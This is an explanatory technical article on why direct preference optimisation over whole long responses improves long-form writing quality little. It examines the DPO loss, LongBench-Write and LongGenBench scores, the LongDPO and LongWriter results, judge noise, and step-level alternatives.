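# Why direct preference optimisation on full responses often does little for long-form writing quality

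## How direct preference optimisation works and how long-form writing is scored

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between texts. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tested it on summarisation, single-turn dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

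Other researchers have since applied DPO to articles, stories and reports of several thousand words, with one preference judgement for each pair of complete texts. Writing quality barely improved in several of these experiments, though it clearly improved in at least one. The weak results may be due to what DPO computes, how researchers build the pairs and, to some extent, how they score the writing.

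### The loss and the implicit reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After pre-training a model on a very large body of text, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they adjust the model to make good example answers to a set of prompts more probable. SFT gives the model no direct information about which answers to avoid.

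In the original recipe for preference pairs, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. That answer is called the chosen one, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected one, $y_l$. In long-form experiments, a judge model (a language model or trained reward model that scores texts) usually replaces the human labellers.

Rafailov and colleagues turn picks into a training signal with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ equals 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the first grows larger than the second.

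Before DPO, the standard approach was to fit a separate reward model to the picks and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. The starting point is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The ideal solution to this problem has a known form. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

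$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry model yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u(x,y_w)-u(x,y_l)\big)\big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad u(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

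Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The implicit reward of an answer, $u(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The training loop no longer includes a separate reward model, and the penalty for drift now comes only from the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

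The loss depends only on the margin, the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so both rewards are zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 20 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the rewards become 2 and −1, the margin is 3, and the loss drops to about 0.05. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen by 10 and that of the rejected one by 40, because the margin would still be 3.

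The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward of a 4,000-word article adds up several thousand small terms, and the preference judgement applies to their total. Standard DPO is also offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. In online training, the model writes new texts as it learns, and those texts are judged.

### Pairs of full responses and pairs of continuations

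The most common way to build pairs for long writing is to have the model write four complete responses to each instruction and have a judge model score them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen text, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected text. Training on these pairs is called whole-response DPO.

Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, set this format beside a different one, in which the two members of a pair are alternative continuations of the same partial text. Write $p$ for that shared beginning, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the chosen and rejected continuations. The margin becomes

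$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,p)}.$$

This kind of training is called step-level DPO. Ping and colleagues allow up to 2,048 tokens per step, which is roughly 1,500 English words and longer than most complete chat answers.

The formula is the ordinary DPO loss applied to different data. Putting the shared beginning back onto both continuations would not change the DPO margin, because the beginning would add the same amount to both implicit rewards and cancel in the subtraction. Two full responses to one instruction may differ in outline, facts, tone and length all at once, and may share no sentence, whereas two continuations differ only after the point where they diverge, and the judge compares them there.

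### Why the experiments start from LongWriter models

Long-form generation has no agreed minimum length. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes it only as generation with lengthy outputs, and includes code for whole repositories as well as documents. In the writing experiments, it means texts of thousands of words, up to 10,000 or 20,000.

Most models of mid-2024 could not write that much in one go. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in August 2024) tested eight models with instructions such as writing an article on the history of the Roman Empire, requesting lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. The maximum output length for all eight was around 2,000 words. Pre-training had included far longer texts, so the team suspected that the limit came from the fine-tuning data, where answers above 2,000 words were very rare.

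They tested this with a controlled experiment. Using the base model GLM-4-9B and 180,000 chat examples, they built three training sets by removing every answer longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models could write at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The first set had lost 28% of the original examples, so comparisons with it are slightly less reliable. But the other two kept 98% and 99.9%, and adding less than 2% of the data, all of it longer answers, doubled the maximum length. This is fairly strong evidence that the lengths in the fine-tuning data set the limit. Preventing a GLM-4-9B chat model from ending its text early did not overcome the limit either, because the model repeated itself and added nothing of substance.

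To fix this, they generated long training examples with a pipeline called AgentWrite. In it, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, outlines the answer with a word count for each paragraph, then writes the paragraphs in order, seeing the earlier ones as it goes. This produced 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Fine-tuning on these and the ordinary chat data produced the LongWriter models, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters and can write between 10,000 and 20,000 words.

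A study of preference training for long-form writing has to start with a model that can already write long texts. The preference pairs normally come from the model's own samples, and if the model stops at 2,000 words, four samples will include no long text to prefer. Ping and colleagues therefore used two LongWriter models, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen2.5-7B. These models have some faults that come from their training data, which AgentWrite generated. Bai and colleagues noticed that AgentWrite's texts could seem mechanical, with a summary or an outlook at the end of almost every paragraph, and that the LongWriter models made awkward transitions and sometimes repeated the same patterns.

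### LongBench-Write: a length score and a quality score

The same team built LongBench-Write, the benchmark used in most of the later comparisons. It has 120 writing prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, drawn from user logs and rewritten by hand. Every prompt states a required length.

The length score $S_l$ measures how close the text comes to that requirement. With $l$ for the required number of words and $l'$ for the actual number, it is

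$$S_l=\begin{cases}100\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{l'/l-1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l'>l,\\[2ex] 100\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{l/l'-1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l'\le l.\end{cases}$$

If a request is for 4,000 words, a text of exactly that length scores 100. A text of 2,000 words is too short by a factor of two, so $l/l'-1$ equals 1 and the score is 50. A text of 8,000 words is too long by the same factor and scores about 67. The score reaches zero at a third of the requested length and at four times that length. Bai and colleagues made the formula harsher on short texts because they considered them the worse failure. The formula measures only length, so padding counts as much as substance.

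For the quality score $S_q$, GPT-4o rates each text from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. The benchmark averages the six ratings and reports the result on a scale up to 100. The instructions tell GPT-4o to be as strict as possible and to disregard whether the text has the requested length. This only partly separates $S_q$ from the length score, because a longer text has more room for breadth and depth. The team attributed its models' better ratings for breadth and depth mainly to longer and more detailed output.

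GPT-4o, the judge, agrees with human readers about as well as they agree with each other, which is moderately well. Four annotators scored outputs for all 120 prompts, giving 480 scores in total. The rank correlation between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.51, compared with 0.55 among the annotators, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Averages over many prompts are steadier, but the models' quality scores still varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points across three evaluation runs, so a gain of half a point could be noise.

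Only 58 of the benchmark's 120 prompts require 2,000 words or more, and only 27 require 4,000 or more; the median is 1,550. More than half of an overall score therefore comes from texts that models could already write at full length before LongWriter. The separate scores for the longest prompts are a better measure of long-form writing, although they rest on few texts. *LongDPO* used only the English half of the benchmark, so its scores for those prompts rest on even fewer.

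### LongGenBench: counting the parts

*LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) avoids judging style by testing requirements that a grader can check one at a time. (Liu and colleagues have a different benchmark with the same name.) The tasks are to write a diary for a year, plan a year of menus, describe a skyscraper floor by floor or lay out a city block by block, in versions of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. In the shorter skyscraper task, the model must write 100 entries of at least 150 words each. Specific demands are scattered through the prompt, such as a small art gallery on floor 11, a company headquarters on floors 32 to 39, and a garden on every tenth floor from floor 20 up. A program splits the output into its parts, and a judge model answers yes or no to whether a given part meets a given demand. The judge model agreed with the human label on all 300 cases that the team labelled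 by hand.

This produces three measures. The completion rate is the share of the required parts that the model wrote at all. STIC-1 and STIC-2 (for "specific task instruction completion") are shares of the specific demands that the model met. STIC-1 is calculated only over the demands that apply to the parts it wrote, and STIC-2 over all demands in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-floor building. Floor 1 must have a coffee shop and a reception desk, and each floor must have a washroom, which makes five demands. The model describes a first floor with a coffee shop and a washroom and a second floor with a washroom, then stops. It described two of the three floors, so its completion rate is 2/3. It met three of the four demands for those two floors, so STIC-1 is 3/4. It met three of all five demands, so STIC-2 is 3/5. A model that stops early can therefore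 have a fairly high STIC-1.

None of these measures rates the prose. The team found substantial repetition in about 45% of long outputs. A diary with 52 dull, nearly identical entries would still have a completion rate of 100%. A higher completion rate means the model finished more of the task, which is useful, but it is weak evidence of quality as LongBench-Write measures it.

Both benchmarks were used mainly in studies from 2024 and 2025. Newer work such as *ArenaRL* (2026) still uses LongBench-Write, but alongside broader tests, chiefly *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues), which has 1,000 tasks, each with its own criteria. Its scores agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for fixed lists of criteria. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests lengths of up to about 100,000 words and runs each prompt five times, because the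 length of a model's output can vary widely between runs.

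## What training on full responses did to long-form scores

The most direct test of whole-response DPO on long-form writing was a baseline in a study by Ping and colleagues. To test their step-level method, they also trained the same models with ordinary DPO on pairs of complete answers, and the average quality score hardly changed. A year earlier, Bai and colleagues had used a similar method on a LongWriter model and reported a clear improvement. Most of the apparent conflict between the two results disappears when one compares them on the same prompts.

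### The baseline recipe

Ping and colleagues drew 2,500 instructions at random from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. They built one pair per instruction in the usual way, by sampling four answers and pairing the best with a random one of the others. They mixed these pairs with UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat answers scored by AI, and trained for 250 steps.

The judge was apparently Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model that scored texts for the step-level method. It rates a text from 1 to 5 on seven principles: accuracy, usefulness, safety, format and logical consistency, full information with little repetition, reading experience, and insight. The reward is the average of the seven ratings. Under its instructions, the judge need not consider whether the text is as long as the user asked for.

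Many of the pairs in this test of long-form training may have been fairly short. Bai and colleagues found that just over 1% of WildChat prompts explicitly ask for more than 2,000 words. At that rate, a random draw of 2,500 prompts would contain only about 25 such requests, and Ping and colleagues mention no filter for long ones. The true share of prompts that call for a long answer is probably higher, because users can want one without stating a number.

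### Average quality hardly changed

The baseline covers the two LongWriter models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives their LongBench-Write quality scores before and after whole-response DPO, grouped by the length each prompt requires.

| Model | Under 500 words | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | Over 4,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama (8B) | 86.00 → 85.78 | 86.90 → 85.46 | 88.30 → 90.53 | 79.20 → 80.90 | 85.10 → 85.66 |
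| LongWriter-Qwen (7B) | 87.99 → 88.23 | 89.37 → 89.16 | 84.84 → 84.09 | 78.13 → 78.82 | 85.08 → 85.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.77 → 90.53 | 91.91 → 92.72 | 87.50 → 86.50 | 82.35 → 80.20 | 87.88 → 87.48 |

One average rose by about half a point, one did not change, and one fell by 0.4. With step-level DPO, the two LongWriter models scored 88.28 and 88.54.

The 14B model is weaker evidence than the other two because it could hardly write long texts even before training. Its length score on requests for more than 4,000 words was 19.57 before training and 18.33 after. A text with 38% of the requested length would score about 19.57. Preference pairs sampled from such a model cannot contain many good texts of 5,000 words, so its results mostly reflect DPO on shorter answers.

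Length scores improved slightly for the two LongWriter models even though the judge ignored length. The Qwen average rose from 79.51 to 81.30. The published Llama average rose from 83.12 to 85.55, but 85.55 is probably an error, because the scores for the four length ranges average 84.67, or 84.04 when weighted by number of prompts. Using the unweighted average, Llama gained about 1.5 points rather than the published 2.4.

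### How small a difference the scores can show

Of the 60 English prompts that Ping and colleagues used, 17 require fewer than 500 words, 20 require 500 to 2,000, 11 require 2,000 to 4,000, and 12 require more than 4,000. The number for the longest range matters most here, and a count of the benchmark's prompts also gives 12. The published scores for single dimensions, such as coherence or clarity, are consistent with this number, since nearly all of them are multiples of 1/48, as they would be if 12 texts were each rated on a scale with four steps from the lowest mark to the highest.

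A single mark from the judge can therefore change the scores noticeably. If GPT-4o gives one text a 4 for coherence instead of a 3, the coherence score for the longest range rises by 2.1 points, and the quality score for that range, which averages six dimensions, rises by 0.35. The Llama model's gain of 1.7 above 4,000 words amounts to five extra marks across 72 ratings, and the Qwen model's gain of 0.7 amounts to two.

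GPT-4o's marks can vary between runs. EvalScope, an open-source toolkit that includes LongBench-Write, runs the judge at a temperature of 0.5, which makes its output partly random. When Ping and colleagues scored their step-level models three times, the averages varied by about 0.5. If that is a standard deviation, and if errors on different prompts are independent, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for an average over 12 prompts and about 1.6 for the difference between two such averages. By this rough estimate, the two LongWriter models' changes above 4,000 words are about the size of the judge's noise or smaller.

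Scores also vary between training runs, and scoring the same model repeatedly does not measure that variation. Ping and colleagues trained three versions of their step-level Llama model that differed only in a threshold for revising weak chosen texts. Above 4,000 words, they scored 80.20, 85.06 and 80.55. The middle setting may be better, but a rise of about five points followed by a similar fall looks a lot like chance. The DPO baselines appear to be single training runs with a fixed random seed.

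The Llama comparison has another weakness. Its "before" scores are identical to those Bai and colleagues had published for English prompts, in all eight combinations of measure and length range, so Ping and colleagues seem to have copied them and scored only the "after" texts themselves. Any difference between the two teams' judging set-ups would then look like an effect of DPO. The Qwen comparison does not have this problem.

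The averages therefore cannot rule out a true gain or loss of about a point. They are evidence against a gain of several points, because none of the three models came close to improving that much.

### Breadth and coherence in the longest texts

Above 4,000 words, gains and losses on different dimensions seem to have partly cancelled out in the average score. After whole-response DPO, the Llama model's breadth and depth score rose from 59.48 to 83.33, while coherence fell from 84.48 to 77.08 and clarity from 81.89 to 77.08. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the model learned to include much more material and organised it less well.

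However, the "before" scores probably come from a different set of prompts than the "after" scores. With 12 texts, a breadth score of 59.48 is impossible, because the nearest possible scores are 58.33 and 60.42. A coherence score of 84.48 is also impossible. Five of the six "before" scores fit a set of 58 texts exactly, and the sixth is off by 0.05. LongBench-Write has 58 prompts, English and Chinese together, that require 2,000 words or more. The "before" row therefore most likely describes those 58 prompts and the "after" row the 12 longest English ones, though this is an inference from the arithmetic that nobody has confirmed. If it is right, comparing the two rows cannot show how DPO affected breadth or coherence.

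Both Qwen rows are consistent with 12 prompts, so they should be a better guide. Breadth rose from 68.75 to 85.41, coherence stayed at 83.33, and reading experience fell by two marks, from 75.00 to 70.83. But the six "after" scores average 81.25, while the published quality score is 78.81. One wrong number could account for this seven-mark gap. If breadth had really been 70.83, for instance, the average would match the published score and the breadth gain would nearly vanish. If the dimension scores are correct, the Qwen model gained about three points above 4,000 words, and its overall average rose by 0.6, whereas the published figures show no change.

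A gain in breadth is plausible, since the judge that picked the training pairs rewarded full information. There is no good evidence that coherence suffered, because the Llama figure is unreliable and the Qwen model's coherence did not change.

### Models completed much more of the task

Results were very different on LongGenBench, where Wu and colleagues count finished parts. At 32,000 tokens, whole-response DPO raised the Llama model's completion rate from 34.50% to 65.24% and the Qwen model's from 58.67% to 82.23%. These gains of about 31 and 24 points show that training on full responses can affect long outputs. Step-level DPO added only about three points more for each model.

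At 16,000 tokens the Llama model rose from 46.00% to 64.99%. The Qwen model already completed 98.94% of the parts and slipped to 95.95%.

| Model at 32,000 tokens | Completion rate | STIC-1 (demands met in the parts written) | STIC-2 (all demands met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama | 34.50 → 65.24 | 33.60 → 32.47 | 10.00 → 20.39 |
| LongWriter-Qwen | 58.67 → 82.23 | 33.58 → 29.02 | 18.93 → 22.33 |

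The other two measures show that the improvement came from the models writing for longer, not from following the instructions for each diary entry or floor any better. After training, the Llama model met twice as many of the prompt's demands because it wrote nearly twice as many of the parts. Within the parts it wrote, the share of demands it met fell by about one point. For the Qwen model, that share fell by more than four points. These results are compatible with the flat quality scores, since LongGenBench does not rate the prose.

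The Llama scores also call for some caution. All six "before" scores on LongGenBench end in a zero, as they would if Ping and colleagues had copied them from a table with one decimal place. In that case, part of the 31-point gain could come from differences between two teams' test runs. The Qwen scores don't have this pattern, and Qwen's 24-point gain is large enough to take seriously by itself.

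Ping and colleagues also checked whether the training damaged other abilities. They found no damage in the Llama model. The Qwen model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many school and university subjects, fell from 74.16 to 63.67 after 250 steps. The lower score may have been copied into the wrong row, since it is identical to the one listed for the step-level Llama model. The Qwen model's school mathematics score barely changed (83.78 before, 83.85 after), which makes a general collapse less likely. But it lost six points on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and four on the other. DPO therefore probably did the Qwen model some harm, though perhaps much less than the MMLU score suggests.

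### The LongWriter result

LongWriter-9B-DPO is the apparent counterexample. Bai and colleagues started from LongWriter-9B, their fine-tuned version of GLM-4-9B, and built 4,000 preference pairs for long-form writing instructions. They too paired the best of four samples with a random one of the other three and trained for 250 steps. But they chose the best sample by a score that combined quality with the LongBench-Write length formula. They also mixed the long pairs with about 50,000 ordinary chat pairs from the data used for GLM-4.

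Across all 120 prompts, the length score rose from 78.6 to 82.6 and the quality score from 82.3 to 85.4. Repeated judging changed either quality score by only 0.3, so judge noise cannot explain the 3.1-point gain. Quality improved most for long texts, by 5.5 points between 2,000 and 4,000 words and by 4.3 above 4,000, compared with 2.0 and 1.3 in the two shorter length ranges.

The training also improved the model's control of length. The mean output fell from 3,371 words to 2,972 for prompts that required 2,477 words on average, and rose from 7,528 to 8,598 for the longest prompts, which required 8,000 on average. The length score above 4,000 words rose from 80.3 to 90.3.

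Four human annotators ranked outputs from several models, and they also preferred the DPO-trained model to LongWriter-9B, though by a modest margin (58% of cases). If that figure rests on one comparison for each of the 120 prompts, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 49% to 67%. Several independent rankings per prompt would make the range narrower. The annotators could also see how long the texts were, so some of their preferences may reflect better length control.

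### What Bai and colleagues found on English prompts

Ping and colleagues write that, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment, DPO alone "did not lead to a substantial performance improvement". At first sight, this comparison seems mistaken. Bai and colleagues stated that DPO effectively improved both quality and length control, in the first version of their paper and again in the version published at ICLR in 2025.

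Their appendix helps explain the disagreement. It gives separate scores for the 60 English prompts, and the quality score did not improve on those. Readers can calculate the Chinese scores from the overall and English scores because each language has half of the prompts.

| LongWriter-9B, before → after DPO | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 prompts | 78.6 → 82.6 | 82.3 → 85.4 |
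| 60 English prompts | 83.0 → 85.7 | 83.5 → 83.1 |
| 60 Chinese prompts (calculated) | 74.2 → 79.5 | 81.1 → 87.7 |

The whole quality gain came from the Chinese prompts. The contrast is sharper above 4,000 words, where the score on the 12 English prompts fell from 77.4 to 75.7 while the score on the 15 Chinese prompts, by the same calculation, rose from about 77 to about 86. Bai and colleagues remark that trends on the English subset are similar to the overall ones, which is true of most comparisons between models in their tables but not of this one.

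Ping and colleagues used only English prompts, and their "before" scores for the Llama model match those in this English table, so they were probably reading it when they called the results consistent. They were right about English prompts. The two teams trained four models with whole-response DPO, and average English quality changed by +0.6, 0.0, −0.4 and −0.4. This agreement is stronger evidence than either experiment alone because the teams used different base models, judges and preference data.

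DPO on complete texts, with a single preference judgement per pair, raised the Chinese score by more than six points. Whatever held the English scores back therefore does not always prevent such training from improving long texts.

Nobody has explained the difference between the languages. The preference data may have been mainly Chinese, since half of the long writing instructions that Bai and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from GLM-4's data, and those were mostly in Chinese. The Chinese scores also started lower, at 81.1, which left more room to improve. GPT-4o may also respond differently to the same change in style in the two languages. The published scores are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

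### Which differences in the recipe matter

Both recipes use four samples, pair the best with a random one and train for 250 steps, so none of these can explain why only one team saw a gain. The recipes differ on length, which Bai and colleagues rewarded for matching the request and the judge in the other experiment ignored. As expected, LongWriter-9B-DPO gained most in length control above 4,000 words. It gained 10 points there over all prompts, compared with 0.3 and 2.2 for the two LongWriter models that Ping and colleagues trained. On English prompts alone it gained only 3.4 points, from 89.6 to 93.0, so its advantage over the other recipe is smaller than it first appears.

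Length selection does not explain the quality gain so easily. It applied to English and Chinese prompts alike, and English quality did not rise.

The ordinary chat pairs are a more serious complication. They outnumbered the long pairs by about twelve to one, so most of what LongWriter-9B-DPO learned may have come from short conversations. GLM-4-9B-chat, which had the same fine-tuning and preference training but without the AgentWrite data, scored 85.5 for quality. LongWriter-9B, which had no preference training, scored 82.3, and DPO raised this to 85.4. The chat pairs could account for much of that recovery. However, the gains were largest on long prompts, where one would expect the 4,000 long pairs to matter most. Training a model on the chat pairs alone would have settled the question, but neither team did so. The UltraFeedback data in the other recipe create the same uncertainty.

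The comparison with GLM-4-9B-chat also shows weaknesses that DPO did not fix. LongWriter-9B-DPO scored higher than the chat model on breadth and depth (72.7 against 65.4) but lower on coherence (87.5 against 90.6), clarity and reading experience. It also scored lower on literature and creative writing (76.1 against 82.6). The team blamed AgentWrite's segmented method of producing the fine-tuning texts. Preference pairs sampled from LongWriter-9B were unlikely to correct this, since all four candidates came from a model with the same tendencies.

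### Later experiments

Newer studies have added little direct evidence. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and the model scored 84.2 for length and 88.4 for quality on LongBench-Write. For comparison, the paper reprinted the 2024 scores of LongWriter-9B and LongWriter-9B-DPO. The newer model's three-point lead in quality over the DPO model is hard to interpret, because it has more than three times as many parameters and a different base model.

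*Deep-Reporter* (2026) used whole-response DPO on Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than those in the earlier experiments, in a system that researches and writes long reports. The 8,000 training pairs averaged 6,946 tokens. In each pair, the chosen example was a complete, human-curated record of a successful task, and the rejected one was the model's own attempt at the same task. Training ended with a loss of 0.024, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-probability ratio of the chosen record exceeded that of the rejected one by about 37, which is tiny per token in sequences this long. The model had learned to separate the two kinds of record almost perfectly, but they may differ in many superficial ways, so the low loss is not evidence that the reports improved.

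DPO can also lower long-form scores. *Antislop* (2025) used it only to stop Gemma-3-12B from producing overused phrases. The model scored 36.6 on a long-form creative writing test with 2,000 banned phrases, 34.8 with 4,000, and 26.9 with 8,000. Over the same range, the variety of its vocabulary fell from 91% to 74% of the original level, while the share of banned phrases it avoided stayed at about 81%. The training pairs targeted particular phrases, so the experiment doesn't test preference judgements on whole texts, but it shows that DPO can achieve its training goal while the writing as a whole gets worse.

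## The view that one verdict on a long text is too coarse

Ping and colleagues attribute the flat results to the preference judgement. They argue that a single verdict on a complete article gives no guidance about its intermediate parts, so the model cannot learn which parts to improve. As a result, they expect the text to lose coherence or miss the requested length. Working out which parts of an output deserve the praise or blame given to the whole is known as the credit assignment problem. The formula that DPO uses to update a model firmly supports their argument.

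### What one training pair does to each token

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin can change only through the log-probabilities under the model in training. The chain rule then gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

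Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Rafailov and colleagues gave this formula when they introduced DPO. They noted that the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order, and that the model can degenerate without it. Written out token by token, the bracket becomes

$$\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t}),$$

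where $y_{w,<t}$ is the part of the chosen text before token $t$. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ stands outside both sums. Every token of the chosen text therefore gets an upward push with the same weight, and every token of the rejected text gets a downward push with that weight, whatever its merit.

Suppose the chosen article has a good opening, but its ninth section contradicts its third. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a margin of zero, DPO gives each token in the opening and the contradiction the same weight, 0.05. If the rejected article contains the best paragraph in either text, each token of that paragraph still gets −0.05. Once the margin reaches 3, the size of the weight drops to about 0.005 for all tokens, good and bad. *TIS-DPO* (2024) also objects that DPO promotes the poor tokens in winning answers along with the rest.

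Tokens with equal weights can still change by different amounts. A token that already has a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. Wording that appears in both texts in similar contexts is pushed up in one and down in the other, and these pushes largely cancel. The chosen text may even become less probable overall, because pushing down the rejected text changes the same parameters. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain in *From r to Q* why this is common. Averaged over texts from the reference model, the implicit reward equals $-\beta$ times a measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model, so it starts at zero and can only fall from there. If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers, those answers must lose probability on average. None of these effects depends on whether a given sentence is good.

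### How often the verdict fits a section

A simple model shows how much a verdict on the whole reveals about a part. Take two texts of $n$ sections each and a judge that always prefers the text with the higher total quality. Assume that section qualities are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. The difference in quality between the two versions of one section then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the difference in totals. For two such normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are positive is $\tfrac14+\arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. Given that one of them is positive, the chance doubles, so the preferred text has the better version of a given section with probability

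$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(1/\sqrt n)}{\pi}.$$

| Sections | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the preferred text has the better version of a section | 100% | 75% | 67% | 60% | 55% | 53% |

With ten sections, the chosen text is better in six on average and worse in four. DPO promotes all ten, so four of the comparisons train the model in the wrong direction. (Reinforcement learning has a related problem, cross-segment interference.) Choosing the best of four samples, as the long-form experiments did, widens the gap in totals, but by the same arithmetic it raises the share of sections in which the chosen text is better to only about 70% for four sections and 62% for ten.

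Step-level DPO reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A step of 2,048 tokens might hold ten paragraphs, and a text of four steps would hold forty. A verdict on the whole text would then be correct for a given paragraph 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a verdict on the step.

The assumption that sections are independent matters most. If the quality differences in any two sections have a correlation of $c$, the term $1/\sqrt n$ becomes $\sqrt{(1+(n-1)c)/n}$. With $c$ at 0.3, the figure for ten sections rises from 60% to 71%, and it never falls below 68% however long the text is. Traits that run through a whole text, such as a stilted tone or a habit of stopping early, have a $c$ close to 1, so a single verdict fits nearly every section. This would explain why whole-response DPO improved completion rates so much. The long-form experiments did not measure $c$ for quality. It may be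 low because all candidates come from one model, which removes differences in general skill, or high because a sample that begins with a better plan may stay better throughout.

Quality can also depend on things that belong to no single section, such as the order of an argument or the consistency of a plot. If this structural quality varies as much as the ten sections put together, the chance that the preferred text has the better version of a given section falls from 60% to 57%. But structure would then account for half of what makes one text better than the other, and only a verdict on the whole text could reward it. Random errors by the judge would also lower the figure, without doing anything to reward structure. The model also assumes that the sections correspond, and two articles with different outlines may have no matching parts to compare.

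### The precedent in mathematics

The case for finer feedback comes mostly from research on mathematical reasoning. Outcome supervision checks only a problem's final answer, while process supervision checks each step. Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared the two for training verifiers, which are models that estimate whether a solution is correct. They used automatic checks for final answers and human judgements for steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an advantage of about 8% for step judgements. The verifiers assessed solutions written by another model, so this result is more about judging solutions than writing them.

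Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, applied the idea to preference pairs. They observed that most wrong solutions begin correctly and go wrong midway, so training a model to reject a complete solution also makes its correct steps less likely. To avoid this, they had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step. They then had the model generate several continuations from the correct steps before it, and kept those that reached the right answer. The first step of a kept continuation became the chosen text, and the wrong step became the rejected text.

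They compared this with ordinary DPO on complete solutions, using 5,000 training examples and the 5,000 problems of the MATH test set.

| Accuracy on MATH | Before | DPO on complete solutions | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

Sampling error on 5,000 problems is about 0.7 points per score. The 0.8-point gap between the two methods for the smaller model could therefore be due to chance, while the 1.6-point gap for the larger model is less likely to be.

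Lai and colleagues also reported that the margin between preferred and undesirable outputs stayed small under ordinary DPO and soon stopped growing. Ping and colleagues cite this finding when they argue that whole-response DPO gives "a less distinct reward margin" and so makes learning harder. The finding only weakly supports a claim about long-form writing. The 3,000 validation examples seem to have come from the Step-DPO data, which would favour the model trained on that format. Complete texts also do not always give small margins, as the *Deep-Reporter* training showed.

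In the same paper, when GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps instead of the model, Step-DPO brought the 7B model to only 55.1%, about the same as DPO on complete solutions. This suggests that locating the error is not enough and that the chosen text must also resemble the model's own writing, but the differences are again within a point, too small to establish this.

Later work extended the approach, still mainly in reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys several successors, including Step-KTO, which uses feedback on both the steps and the final outcome, and methods that use tree search to find good and bad steps.

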